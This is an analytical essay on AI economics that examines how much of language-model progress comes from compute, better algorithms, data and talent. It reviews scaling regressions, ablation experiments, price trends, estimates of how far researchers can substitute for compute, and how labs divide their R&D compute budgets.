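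However, the 5,000-fold increase is a poor measure of how fast frontier compute grew, because Llama 2 was not the best model of its time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, or about 13-fold over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. GPT-4.5 looks strangely inefficient in their results (−1.3 in the table), but it would also look that way if the estimate were too high.

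The estimates also depend on how much performance improves with compute. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. At that rate, compute explains about 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or two-thirds, and the multiplier for shared progress rises from 7.5 to 51.

Mertens and colleagues knew the outside estimates were shaky, so they repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek's V3, with 73.2%, then became the top model at the end of the period, and they still found that compute was the main source of the improvement. But they list V3's compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is 6 times 14.8 trillion tokens times all 671 billion of V3's parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times less.

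By their figures, compute rose about 75-fold from Llama 2 to V3, which accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds that the two scores imply. With the correct figure for V3, compute rose only fourfold, which accounts for about 0.5. If the slope stays the same, better methods and data then account for nearly three-quarters of the improvement.

Compute is probably still the largest factor in the performance of the very best models, but the "80 to 90%" figure depends heavily on uncertain estimates for a few closed models. When counted correctly, DeepSeek's best model from the period is an exception.

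### DeepSeek's place in the ranking

Even if we accept the study's assumptions, the 2.3 multiplier is very imprecise. DeepSeek's developer effect has a standard error of 0.224, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 8 for the multiplier. DeepSeek could therefore be less efficient than the small developers or several times more efficient.

The ranking also changes completely with model size. The table below converts the study's coefficients into efficiency relative to DeepSeek, first for all models and then for the 61 larger ones from major developers.

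| Developer | All models | Larger models only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 27 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Google | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 3.1 | 0.17 |
| Meta | 2.1 | 0.14 |

Microsoft's huge lead comes from small models. Among larger ones, DeepSeek is about as efficient as Microsoft and Google and roughly seven times as efficient as Meta, even with V3's compute overstated 18-fold. Correcting this error would improve DeepSeek's position in both columns. If all its models in the data had V3's design, its 2.3 would become about 40, but the true increase is smaller because its early models were dense.

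The comparison excludes R1. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute these models use to work out an answer. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor.

The difference between frontier models and the rest is more useful for judging DeepSeek than its rank is. If methods help most in matching what another lab has already achieved, a skilled lab with few chips should be good at catching up cheaply but bad at taking the lead. DeepSeek's record up to early 2025 fits this.

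Part of this pattern comes from how tests work. Suppose one lab always has ten times the effective compute of another. On the 0.79 slope, the richer lab scores 69% when the other scores 50%, 95% when the other scores 90%, and 99.5% when the other scores 99%. The gap falls from 19 points to half a point, even though the ratio of their compute hasn't changed. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, proved that the gap narrows this way on any measure with a ceiling. On many measures without one, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, the richer lab keeps or extends its lead. People who judged that R1 had nearly caught up with o1 relied largely on tests with ceilings.

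### Why a developer effect does not measure talent

In this kind of regression, the developer effect includes anything a developer's models have in common that isn't counted as compute. Mertens and colleagues mention good data, fine-tuning methods, teacher models and engineering. Only some of these depend on having exceptional people.

Teacher models, the larger models that smaller ones learn from, may explain much of the ranking. The top two developers, Nvidia at about 61 and Microsoft at 60.5, both specialized in small models trained this way. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the example of efficiency in the table above, by cutting down a finished 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original.

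This saving leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Nvidia had trained the original model on 8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 300 times the compute listed for Minitron and more than Google used for Flan-UL2. A company that already owns the larger model can make Minitron with little compute, but a newcomer would have to train both. Epoch AI cites an older example in which DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, so distillation alone can produce a multiplier of about 30.

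Developers can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. This may make the model better only at that kind of question, but the gain still counts as efficiency in the regression. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a mathematics test, the multiplier for shared progress rose from 7.5 to 11, and they suspect that some developers had deliberately worked on mathematics.

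The differences between models from the same company are a further problem for the talent explanation. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, after the study removes the effects of developer and period. On the mathematics test, the difference is 186-fold. A company's staff doesn't change that much from one model to the next. Some of the spread must come from errors in the data and from models built for other purposes, such as programming. But the spread also suggests that training a model is somewhat unpredictable, and that the same good team can get a bad result.

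The compute figures also leave out experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Suppose two labs train models of the same size, but one first uses ten times as much compute as the other to find the best training recipe. Its model scores higher, and the regression attributes the difference to secret sauce, even though it came from extra compute.

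Some of what the study attributes to compute may also be an indirect effect of talent, because investors give more money to labs with famous researchers, and a lab whose methods work well has more reason to pay for a very large training run. A regression on finished models can't separate these influences, so neither the developer effect nor the compute effect is strong evidence of how scarce good researchers are.

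### How fast methods improve each year

Other researchers have tried to measure how fast the whole field progresses by estimating how much less compute a developer needs each year to get the same result.

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study that arrived at about threefold a year. It assumed that a model's loss depends on its size, the amount of training text and the release date. Leaving out size, the relationship is

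ln L = constant − β ln D − γT,

where L is the loss, D is the amount of text and T is the date in years. β measures how much more text helps, and γ measures how much the loss falls each year with the same amount of text. Dividing γ by β gives the rate of progress in terms of text saved. If β is 0.04 and γ is 0.044, one year of better methods is worth e^(0.044/0.04), or three times as much text.

This result is very sensitive to β. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the study had estimated it at about 0.04, whereas experiments that keep the method fixed put it at about 0.37. With the higher value, the same γ gives e^(0.044/0.37), which is progress of only 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation, because the two estimates could differ for many reasons. (The 2024 study's own explanation is that its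 models were of a different size from those in the experiments.)

Whitfill's explanation is selection bias. The study treats all labs as equally good at any given date, but some have better methods, and labs decide how much text to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the best labs also use the most text, the study attributes the effect of their skill to the text and underestimates progress. If the best labs use less text because they can outperform others without it, the study overestimates progress. In a simulation with a true rate of 45% a year, Whitfill got estimates ranging from 16.5% to 93% when he changed the correlation between skill and the amount of text from 0.5 to −0.5.

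That objection also applies to Mertens and colleagues' work and to nearly every study that compares models after the fact. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, later called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper in an article for Epoch AI.

A later study, again led by Ho, reduces the problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. This first required a scale that covered both old and new models, because most tests become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, using the numbers that best reproduced the scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models that never took the same test can then be placed on the same scale if other tests and models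 connect them.

They then used three families of Llama models from Meta. Models within a family differ in compute but share a training recipe, so the differences in capability show the effect of compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the best models, capability rose by 0.297 a year beyond the gain from compute. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

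This estimate depends on only twelve models from one company. It is fourfold with the slope of the Llama 2 family and twentyfold with that of Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50. They avoided the Minitron problem by removing distilled models from the data, but they assumed that methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and experiments suggest that they don't.

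Some analysts track the models trained with the least compute instead of the most capable ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Barnett works, measures how fast the minimum compute needed to reach each level of capability has fallen. This method is prone to extreme results because each trend is based on a few models. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 244 million.

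| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | loss on text |
| Mertens and colleagues, converted to a yearly rate | about 3.5-fold | not given | shared progress on MMLU-Pro |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | best models on 38 tests |
| Ho and colleagues | 9-fold | 3 to 40 | most efficient models on 38 tests |
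| MIRI | 60-fold | not given | least compute for each capability level |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | Ho's best guess for all training |

Most of these rates lie between threefold and tenfold, and Amodei's fourfold guess falls inside that range. The estimates that follow the cheapest models are the highest, which agrees with what Mertens and colleagues found below the frontier. Ho's tenfold figure is higher than his earlier ones partly because it includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, for which there is little public data.

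If the estimate of tenfold a year is right, V3 was not unusual. Matching a model released seven to ten months earlier should then take 3.8 to 6.8 times less compute, without any allowance for lower quality. That covers most of the plausible range for how much cheaper V3 was than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

But V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year it should have been about a million times as efficient, and Ho doubts that the differences in design could explain so large a gain. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, and some of it from inventions that save more compute as models get larger. If he is right about data, labs buy much of what people call algorithmic progress. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data. Building good datasets takes skill, but a rich lab can also pay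 thousands of people to help.

### Why prices fall faster

The largest recent figure is for the price of using a model, which is a different measure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

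Prices depend on chips and profit margins as well as on methods. Chips account for only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, and dividing the 13-fold figure by 1.49 leaves a fall of almost ninefold.

Profit margins seem to matter more. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. A newcomer that charges far less than the leader may therefore just be accepting a smaller profit. A reader of the article objected that some companies also sell below cost.

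*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Mertens and others, tried to remove these effects. Overall, the price of a given score fell fivefold to tenfold a year. The researchers then looked only at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps margins on those low, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left a price fall of about threefold a year, attributed to better algorithms, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

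Even this lower figure measures the cost of running models, which can fall much faster than the cost of training them. A developer can train a smaller model on more text, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash. This makes the model much cheaper to run but reduces the training cost by less.

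## Experiments that measure each invention separately

Two inventions, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could trace, measured on a logarithmic scale. Instead of using regressions, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured the difference. Both inventions save more compute the more of it a lab uses. The result therefore supports both the view that a few ideas matter enormously and the view that they mainly benefit labs with many chips. It relies on very small models and a long extrapolation.

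### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system, or restores an older version of that part, and measures how much worse the system becomes. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, put back one older component at a time, and retrained the model several times, varying how much each training step adjusted it. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. At that loss, a model is about as uncertain as if choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, so it can barely write a sentence. By the usual rule, one of these runs took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or one two-billionth of V3's final training run.

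| Newer component | What it replaced | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each part of a layer | rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | the Transformer's original encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU in the feed-forward network | GeLU, an older function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | layer normalization | 1.09 |
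| Newer schedule for the size of adjustments | older schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes saves even half the compute. The papers that introduced such improvements generally reported larger gains than later papers did, perhaps because inventors tune their own method more carefully than the one they want to replace.

The combined gain is also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the gains from every change in the table except the optimizer predicts that a Transformer with all of them would be about 3.55 times as efficient. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed these changes all at once, to get something close to the Transformer of 2017, the difference was only 1.33-fold. The modern Transformer's measured advantage over an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

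The parts of a design seem to adapt to one another, so putting one old part into a modern model hurts performance more than that part did in its original design. For example, the AdamW family of optimizers helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore give the inventors too much credit in total.

The size of this effect is less clear. The 21.7-fold prediction includes the same later changes as the 3.55-fold one, so the two shortfalls are mostly one shortfall counted twice. The 1.33 also comes from lines fitted through many training runs, and when the researchers compared individual runs directly, they got 2.7, which isn't far below 3.55.

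### Gains that grow with compute

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes, and fitted this curve to the best results of each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The scaling exponent α determines how quickly the rest, the reducible loss, falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes 19% of the reducible loss with a Transformer and 14% with an LSTM.

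That small difference compounds. To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold (10^1.39), so the Transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, which takes a Transformer about 27 times as much compute to reach.

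The later improvements to the Transformer hardly changed the exponent, which was 0.089 for the 2017 version. Gundlach and colleagues treat these improvements as worth the same at every scale. This may slightly understate their value, which would double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP if the exponent differed by even 0.004.

For the Chinchilla correction, they calculated the gain instead of running an experiment. They took the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

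L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

They then calculated how much extra compute a developer needs when following the older advice of Kaplan and colleagues. With 10²² FLOP, that advice leads to a model with about 41 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens of text, that reaches a loss of 2.23. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 164 billion tokens reaches the same loss with 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the correction makes training 3.4 times as efficient.

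By the same calculation, the correction gives no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a 1.2-fold gain at 10²⁰ and about an 18-fold gain at 10²⁴. Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments in the range where the two rules work about equally well, so they could hardly have noticed their mistake.

The Transformer therefore needed less compute to discover than the Chinchilla correction. It was already several times better than an LSTM in tiny models, which helps explain how eight people with one machine could discover it. The Chinchilla correction shows up only in large training runs, so a small lab would have had little chance of finding it, however good its researchers were.

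### Where the 3,360-fold gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10²² FLOP, the level that the trend for notable models had reached in 2023, and used estimates from other papers for what they had not tested. Because gains multiply, they are easiest to compare by counting how many times each one doubles efficiency.

| Change | Compute multiplier in 2023 | Doublings | Share of doublings |
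|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had used regressions to estimate the gain over the same years at about 22,000-fold. The experiments leave a factor of 6.5 of that gain unexplained, though the regression estimate is very uncertain.

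The Transformer and Chinchilla papers have only 30 authors between them, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that a handful of people account for most of the gains. The Transformer's advantage was much smaller than 352-fold in 2017, and it grew because companies kept buying chips. If compute follows its historical trend, a Transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year even if nobody has another idea, though it doesn't rise at all relative to an older Transformer. The regressions therefore probably count some of the Transformer's growing value as new ideas.

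Gains of this kind also favor compute-rich labs. With LSTMs, a lab with ten times its rival's compute has a 14% lower reducible loss. If both labs switch to Transformers, the gap widens to 19%. The Chinchilla correction gives an 18-fold gain to a lab training at 10²⁴ FLOP but none to a lab training at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

This qualifies Fogelson and colleagues' finding that poorer labs eventually catch up on any test with a maximum score. Their basic model gives all labs the same yearly gain from better methods, which overstates the gain for labs with little compute. Their proof still works if the poorer lab gains more slowly, as long as its effective compute keeps growing, but the gap takes longer to close.

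More compute may also reduce the need for talent. In Forethought's example, if nobody had discovered the Transformer, a badly built one in 2026 would still be about 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. Noticing an improvement that large takes little research taste. At small scale, the same idea may look no better than a carefully tuned version of the old method. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab with few chips will therefore miss some good ideas and waste effort on bad ones.

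The gain from DeepSeek's main design choice, the mixture of experts, may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it and assumed a constant twofold gain. But Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the advantage grew with compute. If sevenfold is right, the total gain rises to about 11,800-fold, the Transformer's share falls from 72% to 63%, and scale-dependent changes account for 97% of the doublings. DeepSeek's savings would then have depended partly on having enough chips to train a very large model.

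### How far the figures can be trusted

All the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The largest LSTM run used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the LSTM's curve to at least 100,000 times that much compute. Even the 29-fold figure is partly a projection, because on the fitted curve an LSTM needs nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the effect of scale may change with scale.

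Small errors in the exponents can change the total a lot over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller and then 25% larger, while keeping the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The paper's first version had put it at 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. The two inventions' share of the doublings varies much less, from about 85% at the bottom of that range to 91% at the top, if the gains from everything else stay the same.

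The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, a small LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On their own curve, the same improvement would otherwise take about eight times the compute, which is as much as the Transformer's whole advantage at that scale. Better settings for large LSTMs might shrink the 352-fold figure considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also left out LSTM variants developed after 2018.

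The experiments probably understate the Transformer's advantage in other ways too. The models read only 128 tokens at a time, so the ability to look far back in a text could not help them. Counting FLOP also leaves out one of the Transformer's main attractions, which is that it keeps chips busy by processing all the tokens of a training text at once.

Results from 2017 provide a check on part of the extrapolation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates from the original Transformer paper's translation tests that the Transformer matched the best earlier systems with 20 to 50 times less compute. Those Transformers took between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, well above the range of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Forethought reports that the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper projected a 91-fold gain for the Transformer at the compute of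 2017. If the comparison is fair, that projection was about two to five times too high. It may not be fair, because translation is a different task and some of the earlier systems weren't LSTMs.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own ablations on two sizes of a small GPT-style model. Methods that they expected to help at any scale, such as rotary encoding, together produced gains of up to 3.5-fold. Methods that they expected to need a lot of compute made the smaller model worse and left the larger one performing about the same as the baseline. These results fit the idea that some gains depend on scale, but two small models can't show how large those gains become with more compute.

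### Better data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues compared designs by their loss on a fixed set of text, so they couldn't measure the effect of better training data. A model's loss depends on how closely the test text resembles its training data, and a model trained on textbooks may do badly on ordinary web pages without being a worse model. Yet better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He compares Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

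*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. It trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute would. The gain from replacing GPT-2's design with that of OLMo 2, an open model, was equivalent to 3.7 times the compute.

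The article's figures for compute suggest that the gains from newer text and newer design depend on each other, although it describes them as mostly independent because adding them together predicts the test scores well. If the two gains multiplied, using the newest text and the newest design together would be worth 44 times the compute. The article reports a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which comes to only 15-fold over six years. This agrees with what Gundlach and colleagues found for changes in design. It also means that credit can't be divided exactly between data and design, because the value of each depends on whether one already has the other.

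Better data may help small labs more than large ones. According to the article, a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. If so, a lab with little compute can gain a lot from skilled work on data, which a rival with far more chips needs less.

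Gundlach and colleagues' study also leaves out post-training, which is everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text. They cite an estimate that reasoning models brought an improvement equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Forethought expects this gain to depend on scale too, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers if the model sometimes produces them, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Ho also notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than the growing value of older inventions does.

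### Would a shortage of compute redirect research?

If the biggest gains need ever more compute, progress should slow when compute stops growing. Using the first version's figures, Forethought calculates that the same inventions raised efficiency 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the compute developers actually had, but would have raised it only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Even that rate is optimistic for the future, because most of the 155-fold gain comes from switching to the Transformer, which the field can do only once.

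Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in an appendix to their economic model of AI research. Suppose a model's capability is

T × min(A, T),

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab gets more compute. A lab with T at 100 could use the same algorithms to reach 10,000.

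But they also give a reason to doubt that progress has to work this way. Researchers may have found ideas that work at large scale because compute was growing and their employers needed such ideas. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have little reason to look for methods that help only with a thousand times more compute, and no way to test them. They might instead look for better ways to use small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change. If it happened in AI, the past importance of large-scale ideas would be a poor guide to what talented people could do with limited compute.

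In the NanoGPT contest, people with a fixed set of chips made training 31 times as fast, and DeepSeek found ways around the H800's slow links. Both are some evidence for this, but neither shows that researchers short of compute could keep improving the best models.

A shortage of compute could also have only a limited effect on what researchers look for. A method that halves the cost of training at every scale is already worth billions of dollars to the richest labs, so they already have a strong reason to look for it. Ho similarly asks why, if large gains of this kind are easy to find, nobody has found them yet. A shortage would mainly lead researchers to put more effort into methods that help small training runs but do little for large ones. Only these methods would narrow a compute-poor lab's disadvantage, because a richer rival can copy anything that works at every scale. But they become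 less useful as the lab's own models grow.

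## Economic estimates of whether researchers can replace compute

If extra researchers could easily make up for missing chips, a small compute budget would not greatly handicap a lab that hired well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure this with data from AI companies. Researchers replace compute easily in one version of their calculation and hardly at all in the other. Company budgets are somewhat more informative. Labs spend most of their research money on compute, which suggests that 10% more compute would help a lab more than 10% more staff. The value of exceptional researchers is harder to estimate, because most of these calculations count people without regard to skill.

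### The elasticity of substitution

Suppose a lab's research effort R depends on its experimental compute K and its number of researchers L. Economists often combine two such inputs like this:

R = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, a lab can in principle reach any level of research effort by hiring, even if it never gets another chip. If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling, because people with no experiments to run eventually add nothing. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling.

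With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, hiring ten times as many researchers while compute stays fixed raises research effort 4.6-fold. This assumes that researchers and compute have equal weights and both start at 1. In that case ρ is 0.612, and 10^0.612 is 4.1. The average of 1 and 4.1 is 2.55, and raising that to the power 1/0.612 gives 4.6. Lower elasticities give much smaller gains.

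| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 330-fold | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.71 | 2.4-fold | 4.9-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.08-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.08-fold |

The formula is symmetric when the weights are equal, so the same ceilings apply to a lab that adds compute without adding people. Progress also doesn't rise in proportion to research effort, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and ideas get harder to find once a field has used up the easy ones.

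### Two answers from the same data

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from what companies bought. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the strength of that response reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, the company uses six times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill per researcher triples. With an elasticity of 0.1, it uses only 7% more, and the bill falls by nearly half.

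They fitted this equation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and all run to 2024. (The years they list add up to only 25 observations.) The estimate was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute very good substitutes.

Their other version accounts for the growth of frontier models. A lab with 10²⁴ FLOP for experiments can run ten experiments at 1% of the size of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. When its training runs grow to 10²⁶ FLOP, the same compute is enough for only one experiment at 1% of their size. If researchers learn mainly from experiments near the frontier, the useful input is the number of these experiments, not the amount of compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with research compute divided by training compute, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model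 doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Both answers come from the fall in wages as a share of labs' research spending. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a larger share of their money on it, as expected if compute can replace researchers. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because frontier models grew so fast. Companies that spend a larger share of their money on something as its price rises probably can't do without it.

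One reason to prefer the version with near-frontier experiments is that accounting for training compute completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the simpler version were right. However, the simpler version uses better data.

Neither has good data. The worst problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the near-frontier version, this assumption fixes the number of experiments at the same value for every company and year, so the data contain no variation in the quantity the calculation is about. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation seems to fit so well, accounting for 98% of the variation. The near-zero estimate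 amounts to finding that labs with the same training compute had about the same number of staff, whatever the price of compute relative to wages.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this and their other guesses. Their headcounts include sales and operations staff. They took wages from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, but had to fill in the rest from job advertisements and salary websites. They also guessed which chips each company was using.

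The high estimate is fragile too. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, and any value below 1 implies a ceiling. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, which is hard to accept for this one. With data from 2020 onwards only, the estimate was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily lie on either side of 1. The low estimate stayed near or below zero in every check, but its standard error was 0.42 when they allowed for errors in the data, so an elasticity of 0.7 can't be ruled out. According to the table above, having ten times the researchers would more than double research effort at an elasticity of 0.7 but add nothing at zero.

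A deeper problem is that AI companies' budgets grew quickly throughout the period. They bought more chips partly because investors gave them more money, and they would have done so at almost any price. Whitfill and Wu tried to address this by using local wages for skilled workers, which change the cost of researchers for reasons unrelated to AI. The two estimates hardly changed (2.77 and 0.13), but this doesn't solve the problem of missing data on research compute.

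### How labs divide their research budgets

Newer, better figures on research compute don't fit the one-to-three assumption. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025, and compared it with the company's reported spending on compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it went into those runs. By this count, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training, while the assumption implies a third as much. Part of the difference is probably due to definitions, since a company may label a large exploratory run as training.

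In January 2026 the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai went public and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu (2026) used the disclosures to repeat the calculation in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They took the FLOP needed to train each released model, assumed that the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in the main stage of training, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00.

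| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, failed runs and unreleased models. The shares are rough, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. The figures also measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

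These budgets help explain how a follower can spend less. If most research compute goes into finding out what works, a lab that already knows what worked elsewhere can skip much of the cost. Followers would then be expected to spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to do so, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the matter.

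Staff cost much less than compute. Epoch AI broke down spending at three companies, though the figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections and don't separate staff from other costs.

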